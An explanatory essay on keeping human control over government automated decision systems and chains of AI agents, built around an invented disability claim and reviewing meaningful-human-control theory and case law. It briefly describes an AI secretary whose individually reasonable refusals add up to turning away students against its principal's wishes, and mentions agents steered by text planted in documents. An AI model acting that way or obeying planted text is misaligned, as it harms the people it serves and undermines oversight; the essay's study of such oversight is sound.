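# Human Control of Large Government Automated Systems: Limits on Delegation and Requirements for Interpretability

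## Government automated systems, chains of delegation and the meaning of human control

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation on which an official acts. Governments use these systems to decide, or help officials decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes, whose visa application gets a closer look, and which family a social worker visits. Some of these decisions are trivial, but others are consequential, meaning that they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as the refusal of a benefit does. The problem of human control is whether people can still understand and constrain such systems once officials no longer make each decision themselves.

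The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. Governments use AI most in public-facing services and internal operations.

The systems differ in how they turn facts into a result. The oldest kind runs fixed rules that somebody wrote in code. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, worked this way. A statistical score adds up recorded facts using weights that analysts estimated from past cases. A well-known example is COMPAS, which some American courts consult on the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In a learned model, training on many examples sets the internal numbers, often millions of them, and nobody writes the resulting rule. London's Metropolitan Police use a learned model for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist.

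The newest kind is a chain of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools or other software to reach a goal someone has given it, and it can pass part of its job to another agent. Chircu, Sebrak and colleagues describe such a chain at the German Federal Employment Agency, where specialised agents turn requests for IT changes into structured tasks for the agency's developers. This chain does not decide anyone's claim, but governments are considering more ambitious uses. The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to bring agents into government work, and in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) officials from several countries describe systems for which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. These officials expect real value from agents, but they also write that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements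 for governing them.

### An invented claim, and how to count its depth

In an invented example, Joan Barker packed orders in a warehouse until multiple sclerosis made her legs unreliable. Some weeks she can walk to the shops, but other weeks she cannot get down the stairs. She claims disability benefit under a statute that grants it to people whose illness prevents them from working reliably. The statute empowers a minister to fill in the details, and the minister turns "reliably" into a table of points. An agency runs the scheme and pays a contractor to process claims. The contractor sets up a coordinating agent, which splits each claim among three sub-agents. One gathers Barker's medical records, another awards points, and the third writes and sends the decision to refuse her claim.

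This is a delegation chain, the ordered series of people, bodies and systems through which authority passes from a lawful decision-maker to the final act. It has five hand-offs: statute to minister, minister to agency, agency to contractor, contractor to coordinating agent, coordinating agent to sub-agent. (The three sub-agents sit side by side under the coordinating agent, so they add one hand-off between them.)

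The chain's length is five. Its delegation depth, a separate measure, is the number of hand-offs between the last person who exercised judgment and the final act. For this count, a person exercises judgment when she weighs the considerations and could have decided the other way. The same software and organisation chart can therefore give quite different depths, depending on who exercises judgment.

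| What people did | Last person to exercise judgment | Hand-offs after that | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A caseworker read Barker's file, decided and sent the refusal herself | Caseworker | None | 0 |
| Nobody read the file; the contractor's staff decided how the agents should treat illnesses that come and go | Contractor's staff | Coordinating agent, sub-agent | 2 |
| The contractor copied the agency's instructions unchanged | Agency's policy team | Contractor, coordinating agent, sub-agent | 3 |
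| The agency, too, passed on the minister's table unchanged | Minister | Agency, contractor, coordinating agent, sub-agent | 4 |

If the caseworker is put back but approves three hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file, the depth is 0 on paper. But she has exercised no judgment, so the count has to start wherever it would have started without her. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this arrangement, which it calls a "moral crumple zone". People in it have no real control over an outcome and serve only to absorb the liability. The paper notes that this can happen when a system requests approval too often and people start to approve by habit.

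The count has a further problem that better record-keeping would not solve. In the last three rows of the table, nobody involved has heard of Joan Barker. The contractor's staff judged a type of case, months before she applied. Someone who thinks that only judgment about the individual matters would say that the depth of her claim is undefined, because there is no such judgment to measure from.

### From weapons talks to tracking and tracing

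The most developed vocabulary for this problem comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats could agree on the phrase partly because nobody had defined it, and it still has no universally accepted definition. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes its spread from defence to automated driving and robot-assisted surgery.

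In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of meaningful human control. They argued that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. They drew on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will, which argued that people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed this mechanism to include machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

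The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. A system meets this requirement if it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on its test pictures, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Because it was tracking the wrong property, it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

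The second is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Tracing extends the familiar idea that drunk drivers who were in no state to prevent a crash are still responsible for it, because they chose to drink.

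Neither condition limits the depth of a chain of delegation. The two philosophers write that tracking must hold "no matter how many system levels" stand between a person and the effect. A chain with a depth of 4 could therefore, in principle, be under meaningful human control, while a chain overseen by a caseworker who approves three hundred files an afternoon might not be.

Barker's claim shows that tracing can hold while tracking fails. Suppose that the agency has a director of decisions who has been trained, can order any test she likes and accepts that a complaint about a refusal is a complaint about her. This satisfies tracing. But the points sub-agent gives heavy weight to whether a file contains a recent letter from a specialist, and Barker has been on the waiting list for fourteen months. Tracking fails, as it did for the husky, because her points would not change if her illness got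 worse, yet she would qualify if the letter were added. The director could have found this out but has not yet done so.

Or suppose that the points are right, so that when the facts of the illness change, the result changes as the legislators intended. The contractor's engineers know exactly what the agents can and cannot do, but they regard every refusal as the agency's responsibility. The agency's officials accept that responsibility but believe that the agents only sort paperwork. Tracking holds for now, while tracing fails because nobody both understands the agents and accepts responsibility for their refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overrate it.

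The 2018 account does not settle whose reasons a system should track. It requires only that they be human and relevant, and names designers, legislators and policy-makers among the candidates. It accepts that a weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon responds to her reasons. By that logic, if Barker's director discovered the problem with the specialist's letter and left it in place to save money, the refusals would be wrong but still under control. This seems too permissive for government. A benefit agency acts under a statute, which gives the legislators' reasons a strong claim to come first, and a system that follows the director against the statute is not under the control that matters in law.

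### Four properties a designer can check

Tracking and tracing are hard to use as design requirements. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) developed them into four properties in *Meaningful human control*, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as test cases.

The system should have an explicit domain of operation that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and the AI should stay inside that domain. In Barker's scheme, the domain might exclude any refusal involving a fluctuating illness. Second, people and AI agents should represent the task and each other's limits in compatible ways, so that "reliably" means the same thing to the caseworker as it does in the sub-agent's instructions. Third, a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to control it. A manager who has the final say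 over hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations has the authority but lacks the ability to control the system. Last, explicit links should connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. These links should ensure that people know when they are making a morally weighty choice, and should let an investigator trace a bad outcome back to the choices behind it.

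A long chain does the most damage to that backward link. The paper cites the "problem of many hands", in which several people contribute to an outcome and none is clearly responsible for it, and adds a "problem of many things" for the technologies that interact in producing it. Barker's refusal involves many people and many technologies.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for human control, but not sufficient. Each property is also a matter of degree, and their paper leaves how much is enough to case-by-case analysis. The properties are therefore more useful for showing that a system lacks human control than for certifying that it has it.

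### What AI agents change

Engineers and lawyers usually classify human oversight by the person's place in the decision process. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. A more recent term, human over the loop, describes a person who controls the system's goals and constraints before it runs.

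*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents push oversight towards the third position. Approving every action an agent takes would defeat the purpose of having one. Reviewing its actions in bulk comes too late to prevent harms that only become visible as a pattern afterwards. The paper's example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense on its own, because the slot is full or the topic is marginal. But over a week the secretary mostly turns away students asking for supervision, a pattern the group head would never have approved.

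To describe what went wrong, they borrow a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the single act (this slot is taken), and distal reasons, the broader plans, values and duties behind it (a supervisor owes her students time). An agent can track proximal reasons perfectly and still miss the distal ones. The same could happen to Barker. A sub-agent might ask for one more document whenever a file looks thin. Each request would be sensible, but over a winter, claimants with severe depression would miss the deadlines and drop out.

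The proposed remedy is a "normative agenda", which the person in charge writes before the agent starts and revises after inspecting what it did. The agenda sets out the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations that should guide it where the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers that require it to hand a case to a person. At the benefit agency, for example, the agent might have to send a caseworker any case involving a condition that varies from week to week. A human therefore remains in or on the loop, and the agenda specifies in advance when to involve them.

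The 2026 account adds "strict moral answerability" to tracing. The person in charge owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault. David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, has objected that nobody can answer for a harm she had no opportunity to foresee. The account's reply is that the person in charge had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type, which is enough for her to owe an explanation but not to deserve blame.

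It is less clear how far this helps a government. Baum and colleagues consider only a single human principal. They set aside cases with several agents, several principals or an institution as principal, and Barker's claim involves all three. They also concede that agendas and inspection records can become mere show, and hold that deployment for a high-risk use should be postponed if current technology cannot meet their requirements.

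### Control for what purpose?

All of these accounts treat control as a single property that a system can have more or less of. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) objects that people want control for different reasons, of which she lists five, and that these reasons call for different arrangements.

If the purpose is safety and accuracy, the place for a person is wherever measurement shows that she reduces errors, which may be nowhere in the individual case. If it is responsibility, almost any assignment will do so long as it is clear. Dignity is more demanding: on most accounts of it, a machine should not take the final step in a grave decision about someone's life, and a human has to be the last link even when she adds nothing to accuracy. A fourth purpose is democratic engagement and consent, which requires that the people subject to a system understand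 it well enough to challenge it. The fifth is institutional stability, for which the mere appearance of control may be enough. (Davidovic does not endorse that last purpose. Her point is that where it is the real one, it will shape the design.)

The purposes can conflict in a single case. Suppose tests showed that caseworkers who review refusals for Barker's agency introduce more errors than they correct. The agency should then remove the caseworkers on grounds of safety but keep them on grounds of dignity, and a more precise definition of "meaningful" would not resolve the conflict.

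Davidovic's objection narrows the scope of tracking and tracing but does not refute them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility, and the conditions serve responsibility best. A system could meet both and still make more mistakes than an alternative system, or leave Barker with no idea why she lost.

### Interpretability, transparency, explanation and contestability

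Discussions of what Barker should be able to know often run four ideas together.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system turns its inputs into an output. Transparency is the degree to which the agency discloses that it uses the system, who built it, what data it draws on and how it performs. Either can exist without the other. A ten-line points table is interpretable to anyone who obtains it, even if the agency keeps it secret. An agency could also publish all of a learned model's millions of numbers without helping the public understand how the model works.

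An explanation is an account of a particular decision. With an interpretable system, it can retrace the system's steps. With an opaque one, engineers often rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. This explanation may not match the actual computation. LIME, a technique that Davidovic mentions, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case to estimate which inputs mattered. The property to look for in an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it reports the factors that produced the output. If the decision letter sent to Barker gives her ability to walk 200 metres as the reason, when the absence of the specialist's letter determined the result, the explanation is clear but unfaithful, and she will argue in her appeal about her walking instead of the missing letter.

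Davidovic adds that the explanation a person needs depends on their job. A caseworker concerned with safety may need to know only when not to trust the system. An official who carries responsibility needs enough information to form a justified belief that using the system is sound. Agents require still more explanation, because it must cover a whole series of actions and hand-offs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for explanations that are faithful, current and actionable enough for a competent person or institution to decide when to permit, halt, reverse or contest an agent's actions.

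Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Explanations help, but they are neither sufficient nor always necessary. Baum and colleagues point out that records people can inspect are only a precondition, because a challenger also needs recognised standing and the resources to use it. A tribunal that hears Barker's claim afresh, with her doctor as a witness, can overturn the refusal without anyone examining the software, but it cannot easily notice that ten thousand other refusals share the same fault.

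### Five views

People who accept most of this still disagree about which safeguard matters most. Some hold that people must keep certain public powers, and that the law should limit how far down a chain officials may delegate the rest. Others would allow a system to make or shape consequential decisions only if people can understand how it works. A third group relies on an official with the power to overrule the system. A fourth would judge an agency by evidence and results, and accept whatever mix of people and software performs best. A fifth group warns that power can shift to automated systems even while all these safeguards stay formally in place.

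## The view that some public powers must stay with people and delegation must be bounded

Defenders of fixed limits start from the idea that a legislature gives a power to a particular office because the public can hold the officeholder to account. Parliament can question her, her superiors can dismiss her, and a court can overturn her decisions. If she passes the power to a system that nobody can question or dismiss, the public loses that control over how the power is used, even when the decision is correct.

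Supporters of this view want limits in place before a system goes live because they think later checks come too late. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that by the time an official reviews an output, someone has already chosen what the system should optimise, which data count and which trade-offs are acceptable. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a city's management platform steers investment towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. It also sends more police to areas with many recorded incidents, and the extra police then record more incidents. Nothing has malfunctioned and no single output is clearly wrong, so a reviewer checking them one by one has no obvious reason to reject any.

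In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales warns that the demand for savings may overwhelm concern for justice in the individual case (Sales, 2025). He also credits automation with speed, consistency and the potential for a good audit trail. But an agency under pressure to save money can usually find a reason to delegate one more task, so a limit that it can waive case by case will probably not last long.

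### The rule against passing power on

The oldest legal limit is the rule that a delegate may not delegate further without authority. It binds anyone to whom a statute gives discretion, and it exists because the legislature chose that person or body and no other. Sales notes that British courts can set aside a decision because the decision-maker delegated its discretion. A statute can authorise delegation expressly or by implication, but even then the delegator must keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably its own.

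In Joan Barker's case, the minister's points table has statutory authority. It is a separate question whether the agency may hire a contractor to award the points, and another whether the contractor may hand that job to a coordinating agent.

This rule would bring government to a halt if applied strictly, because ministers hold far more powers than they could exercise themselves. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal therefore allowed officials to exercise a minister's powers. *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, Illingworth's essay on how the doctrine applies to AI, explains that the official is the minister's alter ego, not her delegate. The official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, so in law no power has been delegated. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, linked this to accountability. In a passage reprinted in the New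 Law Journal, he said that ministers properly receive these functions because they are constitutionally responsible.

Part of that reasoning extends to software. Ministers are too busy to decide every case, which is as good a reason to use software as to use officials. A minister could also accept responsibility in Parliament for what a program did. But in *Oladehinde* (1991), a deportation case, Lord Griffiths said that the decision must come from "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. Illingworth, writing as an essayist and not as a judge, infers from the cases that a minister must consciously hand over the authority and consider whether he can reasonably answer for the result. He doubts that a minister could do this with a machine without first satisfying himself that its decisions were explicable, fair and unbiased.

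Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, gives a fuller account of why an official differs from a program. An organisation can question and discipline a colleague who signs something off, and auditors can keep up with her output. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting text in the documents it reads, while manipulating an official takes more work. People also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas current AI systems write fluently whether or not they have good grounds. Dykstra claims only that delegating to people comes with institutions that took centuries to build, not that it is safe.

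The *Carltona* principle is therefore a poor fit for software that supplies the judgment. If Parliament asks the minister why Barker lost, the minister can call in a caseworker and ask what he was thinking. A software agent would also produce an answer, but it might not describe how the agent reached its decision. An official who uses software as she would use a calculator has delegated nothing, so this problem does not arise.

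British courts also require ministers to make some decisions personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that a 1973 order interning Gerry Adams was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not made the decision himself. Daly reports in *Escape from Carltona?* that the court gave weight to the fact that a person's liberty was at stake, possibly indefinitely. He adds that earlier judges had doubted whether the importance of a decision was relevant.

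Illingworth objects to *Adams* on practical grounds. Before it, courts had let officials issue deportation notices and wind up companies. Now an official facing an urgent case cannot be sure whether it is grave enough to need the minister, and will send it upwards to be safe. Nobody could say with confidence whether a decision about a disability benefit is grave enough. This uncertainty is a real drawback of limits that courts work out afterwards, and a reason to list in advance the decisions that ministers must make themselves.

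### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a tax office letter that its sender had not read. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.157 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official in Hobart typed some details into a template, and the computer system generated and posted a letter. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided whether to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

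All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt, but they ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

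The ruling denies legal force to an automated output when the law requires a decision and no official has made one. It does not forbid agencies to automate. In this case, it protected the agency. On the same reasoning, a refusal that no official had considered might not count as a refusal, which could leave Barker with an undecided claim and nothing to appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented for roughly this reason. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, he wrote, an agency could disown whatever its systems sent out by pointing to what its staff had privately intended. The majority thought such cases would probably be rare. Kerr was sceptical, given how much agencies already relied on automated systems. His test seems to protect the letter's recipient better.

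### Prohibitions in Germany and the United States

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a public authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague statutory term applies. The usual justification for the restriction is that discretion requires an authority to weigh the particular case, which a program following fixed rules does not do.

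The section covers only full automation, so it no longer applies once an official approves the machine's proposal, however briefly she looked at it. Approval by the caseworker who gets through three hundred refusals in an afternoon would be enough to avoid it. Barker's claim would fall outside the section anyway, because German social benefits come under a separate, looser code that permits full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it.

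American federal law sets a similar limit through its rules on contracting. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes using discretion in applying federal authority and making value judgments on the government's behalf, but generally not gathering information or giving advice. Procurement rules forbid agencies to contract out inherently governmental functions and list examples such as commanding military forces, conducting criminal investigations and determining agency policy. The purpose is to keep public power with people whose duty is to the public rather than to a company.

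Congress wrote the definition with contractors in mind, so it is unclear how far it applies to software. An agency that buys a scoring model can argue that it has bought advice. If the agency builds the model itself, there is no contractor for the prohibition to cover. The human contractors in Barker's chain would be more likely to fall under the prohibition than the agents, because the contractor's staff made a value judgment when they decided how to treat illnesses that come and go.

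### EU limits on "cyber delegation"

Herwig Hofmann, a professor of European law, uses the term "cyber delegation" for giving decision-making powers to automated systems. In a chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), he finds that several of the EU's existing rules on delegation could control it.

One limit on delegation binds the legislature itself. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that any limitation of a right be "provided for by law". Hofmann reads this as a built-in non-delegation rule, because legislators cannot let officials or programmers decide when a right may be limited. In 2022, in a case Poland brought over the automatic filtering of online uploads for copyright, the EU's Court of Justice held that legislation limiting a right must set clear and precise rules for doing so, and that the need for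 such rules is greater when the interference comes from an automated process.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts what legislators may delegate to the European Commission. They must keep the essential elements of a policy in the legislation and define there the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate. Hofmann argues that this standard should apply whenever software will exercise the delegated power.

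The oldest limit comes from *Meroni* (1958), in which the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated powers to private bodies. Under the resulting doctrine, an EU institution may not delegate powers it does not have or discretion that the treaties reserve to it, and it must supervise how any delegated powers are used. Later rulings let EU agencies exercise considerable discretion within limits set by legislation. Hofmann suggests that software should receive no more power than an agency could, so that legislators would still be the ones to balance basic values.

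Practice looks weakest on the duty to supervise. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, hires contractors to develop the software that matches fingerprints and faces. For the EU's Entry/Exit System, it must monitor the contractor's performance at least monthly. Yet Hofmann cites research by Oriol Mir, another contributor to the book, which found that eu-LISA would not have access to the data used to train the matching algorithms. It could measure how often the software erred but could not check whether the training data were biased.

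Much of this is Hofmann's construction. The court has seldom described these cases as being about delegation, and he calls the case law young. His argument is that the judges have been applying much the same principles under other names. (Their rulings on systems that go on learning after deployment belong with the demand for systems that people can understand.)

### Fixing the list in advance

Dykstra turns these concerns into a design rule. He accepts that nobody will fully understand a complex system, and asks instead for "accountable partial understanding". An organisation must state what it does and does not understand, tie each claim to evidence that others can inspect, assign a person to answer for it, and update all of this as the system changes.

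Under his principle of bounded delegation, accountable people decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review beforehand and which nobody may delegate. They record these decisions in a policy and revisit it. The agent works within the policy but may not write it. It should also have less authority when the evidence is weak. For example, a cyber-defence agent might briefly isolate part of a network on its own but need an operator's confirmation before making a lasting change.

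When agents delegate to other agents, every chain of delegation must lead back to a person, who must be able to interpret it. For Barker's claim, the record would have to show that the points sub-agent had authority to score her against the minister's table, under what conditions, and who remained answerable for the score. A log showing only that the coordinating agent called the sub-agent at 14:02 would not be enough.

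Dykstra also proposes testing such arrangements by having an auditor change something, such as an agent's permissions, and time how long the system takes to detect that an earlier approval no longer holds. This would give a government something to measure, but none of his three examples (a coding agent, a cyber-defence agent and an update to an insulin pump system) involves an official decision about a citizen's rights.

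Santoro applies this view to public administration. Legislatures would set the prohibitions, agencies would turn them into operating rules, and vendors would have to show that their product complies with those rules before winning a contract. He emphasizes purchasing because that is when a public body formally hands authority over to a system's design.

### Limits on subject, discretion and hand-offs

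A limit on subject matter reserves a whole class of decisions for people, however simple the individual case. A limit on discretion reserves discretionary choices for people, whatever the subject. A limit on hand-offs would cap how many times authority may be passed on.

| Body of law | Subject matter | Discretion | Number of hand-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-delegation rule and *Carltona* | Some grave decisions, such as internment, stay with the minister | Nobody may pass on a discretion without authority | Each needs authority; no maximum |
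| *Pintarich* | No limit | An official must reach a conclusion before a tax-interest waiver counts | No limit |
| Section 35a (Germany) | No limit | No full automation where the authority has a choice or a margin of assessment | No limit |
| Inherently governmental functions (US) | Listed functions, such as military command, stay with federal employees | Discretion in applying federal authority stays with them too | Bars the hand-off to a contractor; no maximum for others |
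| EU law, as Hofmann reads it | Essential policy choices stay in legislation | Only discretion that legislation has circumscribed may pass on | The delegator must supervise; no maximum |

The last column is nearly empty. The non-delegation rule comes closest, but it applies to each link separately, so a chain of twenty properly authorised hand-offs would pass. *Carltona* works against counting hand-offs because it treats minister and official as one. In *Pintarich*, power ran from the Commissioner to a Deputy Commissioner, then to the Hobart official, and from him to a template. Nobody disputed the official's authority. The problem arose at the final step and would have arisen there in a shorter chain too.

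This gap probably mattered less when every hand-off needed a letter of appointment or a signed contract, but an agent can add one in seconds. Dykstra's rule also sets a condition for each step without limiting the number of steps. The case for a numerical limit depends on whether control weakens as hand-offs accumulate and whether software can enforce a cap. One drawback is that a limit would treat a well-specified chain of four the same as a careless one. Existing law currently provides little support for such a limit.

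### Can a statute authorise any delegation?

Sceptics reply that legislatures can weaken or remove these limits whenever they wish. Section 35a is part of an ordinary statute, so a later statute can make exceptions to it. Justice Kerr pointed out that Australia's Business Names Registration Act of 2011 already lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. The British Parliament could pass a similar provision for disability benefits, which would make *Carltona* irrelevant to those decisions.

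The sceptics are right about much of the law described here, but not about the EU, where the Charter and the treaties also bind the legislature. Even there, the rules mostly require legislators to set the conditions for automation themselves, and leave them plenty of room to permit it.

Elsewhere the limits are defaults, but a minister who wants to automate a power must still ask for permission in public, and there is a record of who gave it. The value of this safeguard depends on how closely legislators examine the request. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, report that British government bodies have used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood, and argue that neither Parliament nor the courts are well equipped to scrutinise them. They propose compulsory impact assessments before government deploys or buys a system, and audits that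 would give judges better information. Without such measures, legislators could approve a clause on automated decisions with little idea of which judgments they were delegating.

The objection also overstates what authorisation does. A statute could make the refusal of Barker's claim valid even if only agents had considered it. But as Dykstra observes, an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for it to, so the statute would still have to name the person who must explain the refusal to Barker.

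## The view that consequential decisions need systems people can understand

A statute can name the official who must explain Joan Barker's refusal to her, but that official first has to know how the agents reached it. Some people conclude that the state should not use systems it cannot follow for consequential decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. The state owes people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them.
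2. Those reasons must be the ones that produced the decision.
3. An agency that cannot follow its own system cannot give those reasons.
4. The agency may therefore not use that system for such decisions.

The duty to give reasons is well established in EU law. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, derive it from the principles of good administration, which bind EU bodies and member states. Reasons let a person judge whether she has grounds to challenge a decision, and they let a court check whether the authority applied the criteria in the law. English common law recognises no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one and judges require reasons where fairness demands them.

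Opaque systems make it hard to give the real reasons. Galetta and Hofmann describe a proposal to use a second program that would take an opaque system's output and reconstruct a possible reason for it. Because its makers would have trained it on reasons the law accepts, its account could differ from what had really driven the decision. A refusal letter that blamed Barker's walking instead of the missing specialist's letter would be an account of this kind. (How often explanation methods go wrong like this is a question for experiments.)

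An agency also cannot pass on information it does not have. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) observes that organisations using automated decisions, and the staff who review them, may be unable to obtain or understand information about how the system works.

In 2006, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an authority in a similar position. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish nationals, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the Court, recounts the ruling. The Court held that Spain had broken EU law by not checking whether the two posed a genuine and serious threat, and that Germany should have supplied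 the information needed to check. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, said that automatically adopting an alert delegates the decision to whoever issued it.

The case supports the first three steps better than the last. The Court told Spain to find out why the alerts existed before acting on them, but did not tell it to stop using the database. By the same logic, an agency could use an opaque system to choose which files to read first, as long as a caseworker then decided each claim for reasons the caseworker could state. The argument justifies a ban only where the system's output effectively settles the claim. Galetta and Hofmann warn that this happens more often than it appears to, because the official who formally makes the decision may have neither the time nor the means to repeat the system's search.

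### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Banning opaque systems would have serious drawbacks if no other systems could do the work. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued on technical grounds that opaque systems are usually unnecessary in her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

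Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and a reader cannot tell whether a given case is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation.

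She also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts such as age or number of convictions. Her main example is the COMPAS reoffending score, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else.

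A defendant could check these rules against his own record in a minute, but when a score depends on more than 130 inputs, a typing error can change it without anyone noticing. Rudin also argues that such short lists probably exist elsewhere, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

Her proposed rule, which is more modest than her paper's title, is that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task.

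Rudin's rule therefore permits an opaque system if it is actually more accurate. The argument from reasons does not, because a claimant is owed the real grounds for her refusal even if the system makes fewer mistakes. How often the two positions conflict depends on how much accuracy interpretable systems lose in practice. The COMPAS example is also less helpful for a claim like Barker's. A ten-line table could be used to score her claim, but only after something had extracted the relevant facts from several years of doctors' letters. If a language model did that, it would remain opaque even if the table were clear.

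### Systems that change their own rules

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a bill that let the administration make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). Senators who opposed the bill argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so the administration would no longer know which rules it had applied.

The Council upheld the bill because of the accompanying safeguards. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, explain the main ways the algorithm works. An official who hears an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council also held that the agency must have enough command of the system and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the system handled her case. It concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that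 can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

The prohibition does not cover decisions in which an official plays a real part. It also does not mention models that engineers train once and then freeze, which can be completely opaque even though they never revise their rules. But the duty to explain the handling of a case in detail applies to frozen models too. By the Council's reasoning, an agency that cannot meet this duty should not let such a model decide alone. A French court might never reach this question in Barker's case, because the bill also barred decisions based solely on algorithms that process sensitive data, which includes health records.

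The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger data to national police units, which run automated checks against databases and "pre-determined criteria". Such criteria might pick out someone who bought a last-minute ticket in cash for a route that drug traffickers use. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. Biltgen reports that five out of every six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

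The Court upheld the directive but read it strictly. Because the criteria must be pre-determined, police units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, who could then be left without an effective judicial remedy. A court reviewing the decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

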